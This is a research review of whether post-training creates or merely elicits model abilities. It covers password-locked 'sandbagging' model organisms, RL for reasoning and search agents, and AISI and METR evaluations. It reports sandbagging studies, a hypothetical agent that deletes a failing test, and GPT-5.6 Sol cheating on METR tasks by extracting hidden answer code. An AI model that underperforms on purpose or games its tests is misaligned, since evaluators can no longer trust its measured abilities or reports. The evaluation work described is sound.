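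A model can fail every attempt in a test and still be able to solve the task. After 0 successes in 64 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^64 = 0.05, or about 4.6%. A model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the task within 200 attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. That many attempts may be practical for a short mathematics problem but rarely for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The limit also applies only to the prompt, scaffold and temperature used in the test, so the success rate could be higher with better ones.

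### What fixes the accessible set?

Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. The type of training doesn't determine which of the two occurs. Imitation can teach a model solutions that the base model would never have found, while reinforcement learning may only favour answers that the base model already gives occasionally.

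Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of giving response *y*, *R*(*y*) the reward for that response, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is a model that gives *y* the probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This has the form of what physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. It minimises a quantity that resembles the free energy of a physical system, so Li and Liu call their approach a free-energy perspective.) Suppose 0.1% of the base model's repairs are correct, and a correct repair earns a reward of 1 and any other 0. With β = 0.5, training raises the success rate to only 0.7%. With β = 0.2 it reaches 13%, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 96%. This looks like a sudden new ability, yet the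 formula has only reweighted repairs that the base model could already produce.

Some behaviours are harder to reach because they require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Li and Liu call this a barrier, and long tool use is one of their examples. Search, tools and rewards for partial progress can take a model past a barrier, which Li and Liu regard as a change in what the model can reach. Other behaviours have a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot make them occur.

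It is hard to say where the accessible set ends. Li and Liu define it relative to the base model, the sampling method, the signal that identifies successes and the compute budget, and they concede that it has no unique estimator. The budget makes a large difference. A repair with a success rate of 0.1% has a 6% chance of appearing in 64 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. If training then makes this repair reliable, a laboratory with a budget of 64 attempts would probably call the result creation, and one with a budget of 5,000 would probably call it elicitation.

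Barriers have the same problem. An agent that must get 50 steps right, and gets each one right 80% of the time, finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. Whether that counts as a barrier or a rare success depends on the tester's budget. Because of the softmax, hardly any behaviour has a probability of exactly zero.

The definition is useful because it requires anyone who claims that training created an ability to state a budget, preferably before running the test. It doesn't identify a natural boundary between old and new abilities. One defensible budget for the base model is as much computation as the training run used.

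### Abilities that researchers planted

Researchers don't know everything an ordinary model can do, so they can't tell whether an elicitation method has found all its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide known abilities unless the prompt contains a password. For one of these password-locked models, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model to write good code with the password and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, without it. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without the password. Such models stand in for sandbagging, in which a model strategically does worse on a test than it could.

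Fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too, even when each kind had its own password.

Training on demonstrations did not always recover the full ability. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but stayed below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. On explaining errors in code, a large gap remained even with good demonstrations. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but struggled on mathematics, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct answer to reward. When the locked model produced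 random tokens instead of imitating a weak model, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The ability was in the weights in all these cases, so a failed training run is poor evidence that an ability is absent.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the test as a game between two teams. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them locked, and the other team tried to identify the locked ones. The second team added worked examples to the prompts and tried sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Prompting raised the scores of some models that weren't locked more than it raised the score of Cedar, one of the locked models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full hidden performance of both locked models, although the team tried this on the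 other, Oak, only after the game. Training on a different task helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises.

Later results conflict on which method is better. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the scores with and without the password. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result on two locked Mistral models. They also tested versions locked more firmly with circuit breaking, a form of retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values.

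| Accuracy without the password | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
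| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On the ordinary locks, prompting clearly beat fine-tuning, which also varied a lot between runs. On the locked base model, five trials of full fine-tuning had a spread of 17 points. These results probably conflict with the auditing game because how well prompting works depends heavily on how thoroughly the model was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, whereas the team that built Cedar was trying to defeat testers who used such prompts.

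Fine-tuning can fail too. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, even though the model's accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original's. Fine-tuning did much better on the circuit-broken base model in the table, so locks of the same type can differ in strength.

The choice of measurement can also mislead. Le and colleagues developed a method that sets some of a model's internal activations to the values they have in its honest state, without changing any weights. On a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

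All this evidence comes from artificial cases. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes four ways to plant a lock: prompting, imitation, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. They don't seem to be interchangeable. An edit that Le and colleagues fitted to a lock made by prompting recovered about 0% when they applied it to one made by fine-tuning. A naturally hidden ability could differ from all of these. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that planted abilities may be unusually easy to bring out, because they had trained their model to perform well with the password. An agent that usually fails at long repairs may have only parts of the skill, which it combines unreliably, rather than a complete skill to unlock. Most of the tests also used short questions with clear answers, and none measures what a model could do with better tools or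 a better scaffold.

### What cheap training shows

The results on locked models suggest more generally that if a few examples are enough to produce an ability, the model probably had it already. One worked solution can't contain the skill to solve hundreds of different programming problems, so most of that skill must already have been in the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports an extreme case, in which training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters eliminated up to half of a pretrained model's shortfall in performance.

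Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in from its training examples. For each example, they record the model's prediction error before it trains on that example, in bits. They subtract the finished model's average error on new examples and add up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (error on example *i* before training on it − final error on new examples)

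Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start with an error of 5 bits and finish at 1 bit. One drops to 1 bit after the first example, so its error above that final level, summed over all the examples, is 4 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, and its total is about 200 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's maximum performance.

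However, a small total doesn't prove that the ability was already in the model. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a model can learn a simple new rule very quickly. Early gains may also come from learning the answer format.

The auditing game produced several false signals of this kind. After training on one demonstration, a harmless model called Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, but only by copying winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, though the password added only 13. Either the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do, or the demonstration taught it something. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest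 gain on the test, which somewhat inflates every gain.

Better controls can rule out some of these explanations. The test tasks should differ enough from the demonstration that copying can't help, and the same training should barely improve a model known to lack the ability. The most convincing evidence comes from demonstrations too poor to teach the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the weak model those locked models already imitated, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of four tasks. Similarly, the locked models that outperformed Llama 7B after learning from it could not have copied their extra correct answers from it.

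Needing a lot of training is much weaker evidence that an ability was absent. The ability may still have been there, as with the models that needed a few hundred examples for MMLU and the circuit-broken models that resisted fine-tuning. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, although both kinds had the ability.

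Training that uses little compute can still give a model a lot of information. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pre-training, which makes it look like elicitation of existing abilities. But the run included about 5.3 million attempts, and a pass-or-fail check on each can supply up to one bit. The model could therefore have taken in millions of bits about which answers were right, far more than the few bits that would suggest an ability was already there.

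## Does reinforcement learning teach agents new skills or bring out old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should solve the same tasks given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison across many models and concluded that the starting model limits which tasks the trained model can solve. Later studies used tasks that combine several skills, including searches by an agent, and some reported gains beyond that limit. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many attempts each study allowed and which parts of the solution its model had before training.

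### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared purely pre-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For programming and for questions about images, the starting models already had some fine-tuning. The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and attempted each problem up to hundreds of times.

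On a single attempt, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30%. As attempts increased into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the curves cross because training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found many problems that only the starting model could solve and very few that only the trained model could.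 The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, as one would expect if it could already produce them.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Their single-attempt scores all stayed far below the starting model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues treat as an approximate upper bound. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its score at large *k*.

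In a talk at the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues reported that the pattern also held for Magistral Medium, a model with near-frontier reasoning that its developer trained purely by reinforcement learning. They contrasted such models with AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in one game surprised experts. A game of Go can proceed in about 10^768 ways, but a language model can write about 10^10,000 different answers, so it rarely finds rewarded answers that pre-training made unlikely. The contrast isn't complete, because AlphaGo also began by imitating human games and still found new moves.

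### Lucky guesses and short training runs

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that lucky guesses inflate the starting model's score at large *k*. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its purely pre-trained starting model at every *k* up to 1,024.

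Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

(1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, the average advantage is +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though the reward never checks it. But the correct reasoning has to occur in some attempts already, so the theory is compatible with the view that training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

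Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The starting model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a wrong program rarely passes every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though six problems are too few to show how much it explains on AIME. Wen and colleagues also cite a study in which a trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems, so the evidence from programming is mixed too.

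The training runs may also have been too short. Wen and colleagues mention a conjecture that earlier experiments covered a single subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. But in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell as training continued, so more steps of the same kind are not always enough.

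Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics and saved 13 versions during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Applying the same autoencoder to all 13 let them follow each feature from one version to the next.

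The changes were small and mostly near the network's output. The features that grew stronger corresponded more to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the markers around answers than to the content of the problems. Du and colleagues then artificially strengthened these features in the model as it was before training.

| Version of the model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
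|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the gain on the strict measure came from formatting answers in a way the grader accepts. A further 2,000 training steps did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format were counted. This is only modest evidence that longer training adds something, because the confidence intervals published for similar scores are about 16 points wide.

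Du and colleagues also collected 29 GSM8K problems that another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the untrained version 64 times per problem, it solved all 29. But the untrained version already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts on average, and had counted as failing only because its most likely answer was wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

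Prompting also comes closer to matching reinforcement learning on easy problems than on hard ones. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a harder set, the examples produced only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

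### When the parts are known but the whole is not

Errors compound over the steps of a task, as in the 50-step leap-year repair, so improving individual steps can make a whole problem solvable. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the problem on about 0.24% of attempts, and will probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model solves the problem on about 17% of attempts. The training has only improved skills the model already had, but a problem that looked impossible is now solvable in practice.

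Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented algebraic systems, to make sure the models hadn't seen the problems before. In one system, the model adds three letters to three others, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. They trained instruction-following Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards, and those averaged about 60%.

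This is good evidence that models can learn to solve new combinations by practising the parts. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability based on a limit of 128 attempts, and with more attempts the models might have solved some of these problems before training. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

Chains in these systems repeat one kind of operation in an order the problem supplies, but practising the parts seems to help less when the model has to work out how different skills fit together. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, yet in almost all cases failed to generalise to problems that needed two of them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional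 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on isolated skills may not be enough, whereas training on combined tasks improves the individual skills too. For example, an agent may know how to search a database and update a calendar, but still not use the search result to choose the right entry.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without any examples of them combined. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the new ability transferred to other settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced no improvement on chains of algebra problems when the fine-tuning data contained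 no chains, even though the model could solve each part. When the data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. The paper acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result and suggests that the answer depends on the setting.

Once a model has some ability to combine skills, training often extends it. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

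The new combinations can have an unfamiliar structure as well as more steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they hadn't practised. They remained weak at expressions nested to the right, such as *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* − *d*)).

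### An agent that searches

The number of steps an agent can take in each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts, because the agent can gather information between steps. For example, to answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the agent first has to find the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer.

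Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each allows at most *T* rounds of interaction. They make a separate set of attempts for each *T* and apply the standard pass@k estimator to each set. With *T* = 0 the agent has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k, so an improvement that appears only at higher *T* must involve the tools.

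Allowing more rounds can lower an agent's score, even though the agent could leave the extra rounds unused, because agents behave differently under different limits. The untrained agent's single-attempt score on one type of question was 31.6% with two rounds and 18.6% with five.

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and gave it one tool, a search over ten paragraphs. Two of the paragraphs contained the needed facts. They tested 100 problems of each of three types:

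- mathematics without search;
- comparison questions, which need two facts that the agent can look up separately;
- bridge questions, such as the one about the film director, where the second search depends on the first result.

Two versions of the agent were trained on the same 200 problems, half of them comparison questions and half bridge questions. One learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward only for correct answers. The other learned by imitating one worked solution per problem. In testing, each agent made 64 attempts at every problem, with up to five rounds of search where search was available.

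| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

The curves for the bridge questions also ran the opposite way from those in the work by Yue and colleagues.

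| Attempts per bridge question | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 81% |

The trained agent was slightly worse on a single attempt but better when given more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that need sequential search.

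The sample is too small to support this firmly. If training made no difference, each question on which the two agents disagree would be equally likely to favor either one. Six such questions would then split 5 to 1 or more unevenly by chance with a probability of 14/64, or about 22%.

The comparison questions also split 5 to 1, although Zhai and colleagues call the gain on them small and the gain on bridge questions substantial. Together, the two types split 10 to 2, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.04. This is better evidence that training on search helped, but not that it helped sequential search in particular.

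Chance in the agent's attempts and in the training run can also affect the results. Testing the same agent twice would give different results on some of the questions it rarely solves. The trained agent's score on bridge questions rose from 78% at step 850 to 81% at step 1,000, a change almost as large as its final lead of four points. Another version, with an added reward for finding new sets of paragraphs, gained four questions and lost three, though an interruption ended its training early.

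The comparison with imitation is stronger. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating agent failed, and the reverse happened once. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 22/1,024, or about 0.02. But this is one comparison among several, and the imitating agent did better on mathematics. The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning took the agent beyond its starting point, because part of the difference comes from imitation making the agent worse.

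The imitation was also narrow, because Zhai and colleagues built the worked solutions from a fixed template in which the agent searches for the exact titles of the two relevant paragraphs. After imitating them, the agent used an average of 14.7 different series of searches in its 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40.1 before training and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. This loss of variety probably explains why extra attempts helped it less. Imitating varied solutions from a stronger model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, could have had a different effect.

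Zhai and colleagues also found that both the untrained agent and the one trained by reinforcement learning gained little from more than two rounds of search, so training hadn't taught the agent to use longer chains of searches. The trained agent's searches were fairly predictable to the untrained model, but the reasoning around them was less so. On the five bridge questions that only the trained agent solved, the untrained agent typically found the right first paragraph but then repeated its question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name into its next search.

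They conclude from this that training reweights the model's existing strategies towards the ones that more often lead to a correct answer, without adding many new ones. This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition of an expanded boundary, which requires a problem that the untrained agent could never solve, even with unlimited attempts. Reweighting alone can't make such a problem solvable, but it can make a rare success frequent enough to appear within 64 attempts. If their account of the mechanism is right, the experiment is best read as showing a possible gain in what the agent can solve in a limited number of attempts.

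### Amplifying, combining and acquiring

Qu argues that no single answer covers all these cases, because the effect of training depends on what the starting model can already do. She proposes measuring two things before training. Support for the full solution is how often the model completes the whole task within a feasible number of attempts. Coverage of the parts is how reliably the model carries out each part when someone sets it up. Coverage equals the success rate on the weakest part, since one missing part can block the whole solution.

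If the model already produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them, and scores should rise mostly at small *k*, as they did in Yue and colleagues' study and on the 29 problems Du and colleagues examined. If the model can produce the parts of a solution but rarely combines them, the task is composition-limited, and successful training should raise scores at large *k* as well. The results on chained problems fit this case, as do those on the bridge questions if that gain is real. If the model lacks some of the parts, the task is acquisition-limited, and a reward for correct answers has almost nothing to reinforce. The near-zero scores in *OMEGA* on problems that needed new strategies may be an example.

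For the leap-year repair, a tester could check each step separately by telling the agent which file contains the fault and asking for the edit, or by supplying a correct edit and asking for a test. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. A large improvement over its unaided success rate would suggest that the model has trouble combining the steps.

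Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying *F* and then *G* to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including both *F* and *G*. Qu gave three small models different supervised fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" results are averages over three runs.

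| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| *F*, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| *F* and *G* separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| *F* and *G*, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

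The two Qwen models carried out *F* and *G* almost perfectly in isolation but never produced a complete solution, so they got no reward to learn from. With 100 combined examples, both solved some problems before reinforcement learning, which then raised their scores even at 64 attempts. This supports the result in *Select and Improve* that models may need some experience of combining skills before reinforcement learning.

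Gemma is an exception. It also failed every test problem before reinforcement learning, but it solved about half of them afterwards. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. So even very rare successes during training can be enough to get learning started, and a test on other problems can miss them. A similar difference might explain the conflict between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve*, although nobody has shown this.

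The experiment supports the importance of full solutions more clearly than the value of measuring the parts. After learning *F* and seeing 300 combined examples, the models sometimes used *G* correctly inside a whole solution but almost always failed when asked for *G* alone. A tester would have concluded that they lacked a necessary part, even though reinforcement learning later succeeded. Qu accepts that measuring the parts has not yet been shown to improve predictions, and she has no principled way to set the thresholds between the regimes. The experiment used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and a puzzle whose parts are known exactly. A real code repair can be done in many valid ways, and researchers may disagree about what its parts are.

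### From small models to frontier agents

Small models offer good evidence about the mechanism, because reinforcement learning from a model's own attempts can't reward a solution that never occurs, whatever the model's size. But the more attempts a model makes in training, the more likely it is to produce a rare solution. Zhai and colleagues trained their agent on about 16,000 attempts, in 55 hours on one graphics card, whereas DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero included about 5.3 million. If a useful strategy appeared once in 100,000 attempts, it would occur on average about 53 times in the larger run and 0.16 times in the smaller. A test with 64 or 128 attempts would almost certainly miss it in both cases.

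Gains from training can also build on each other. As an agent improves at separate skills, it can begin to succeed at harder tasks and learn from those successes, and with varied tasks this can happen repeatedly. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current training in the open-source community. They list more computation, more varied environments, rewards for intermediate steps and interaction with tools as possible ways past the limit they found. Companies building frontier agents already do much of this, so the finding is only weak evidence that those agents face the same limit.

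On the other hand, frontier models start with far more ability from pre-training, so more of their gains could come from amplifying solutions they already produce. Magistral Medium is some evidence for this, since it was a strong model and still didn't surpass its starting model at large *k*. But the version tested dates from June 2025, and the test covered reasoning rather than long tasks with tools.

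Frontier developers also rarely use reinforcement learning alone. Extra pre-training and imitation can supply missing parts of a skill, which reinforcement learning can then combine and make reliable. An agent may therefore gain a skill during post-training that its original pre-trained model didn't have in any practical sense, even if reinforcement learning only strengthened what the earlier stages had added.

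## Do dangerous abilities and behaviours jump in the same way?

Suppose an agent working on the leap-year repair deletes the failing test instead of fixing the code. Its ability determines whether it can do this, and its propensity, the tendency to act in a certain way when there is a choice, determines how often it does. A scaffold can remove the ability by write-protecting the tests, or change the propensity by adding an instruction to leave them alone. Reinforcement learning can also change both. If two of eight attempts pass, one through a real repair and the other by deleting the test, GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73 because both receive the same reward.

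### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers ten attempts by each leading model, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

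The number of completions jumped from zero, but the average number of steps rose by less than 40%. If all steps are equally reliable and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies 95.3% reliability per step, and 22 steps implies 97.6%. At those rates, the two models would finish about 22% and 46% of their attempts. These predictions are rough because the real steps differ in difficulty, but halving the error rate per step could plausibly turn a model that seldom finishes into one that often does. The sample is also very small. With only ten attempts, a split as uneven as 0 against 3 would occur about 21% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

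In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (two-sided p about 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, so it probably was more capable. AISI concludes that later versions of one model can change estimates of what frontier systems can do. It doesn't state what Anthropic changed between the two checkpoints. Further reinforcement learning is a plausible guess, but nothing published confirms it.

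The agent started all these attempts with access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### More tokens for an unchanged model

A cleaner test of elicitation keeps the model fixed and changes only its token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would therefore have missed the ability of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to finish it. The average number of steps was still rising at the limit of 100 million.

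The same happens on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, where twenty times as many tokens lengthened 80% time horizons six- or sevenfold without any change to the weights. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the leading models' horizon grew from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI said in May takes an expert 12 hours.

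Much of this ability was cheap to reach. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10. So the models could already do these tasks with a feasible elicitation budget when they failed them in shorter tests.

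Some of the gain also came from the scaffold, which gave agents a compaction tool to condense their history, though AISI can't say precisely how much. Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so at least some of the ability to use a long run must lie in the model. The pace of progress therefore also depends on the budget. Over the past year, the trend in AISI's hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

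Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that long runs help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, hacking is one of the dangerous abilities that tests with short runs are most likely to underestimate.

### When an agent cheats on the test

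A model's propensity to cheat can also distort measurements of its ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon with its usual ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested that way. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

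The horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Length of task completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate of the task length at which Sol's success rate falls to 50% depends on only a few very long tasks. If METR counts cheating on them as success, Sol's success rate hardly falls over the suite's range of task lengths, and the estimate is far longer than the longest task. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, several of the most informative tasks have no data.

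The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same weights, scaffold and attempts. AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data (for the 80% horizon). At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year and a half.

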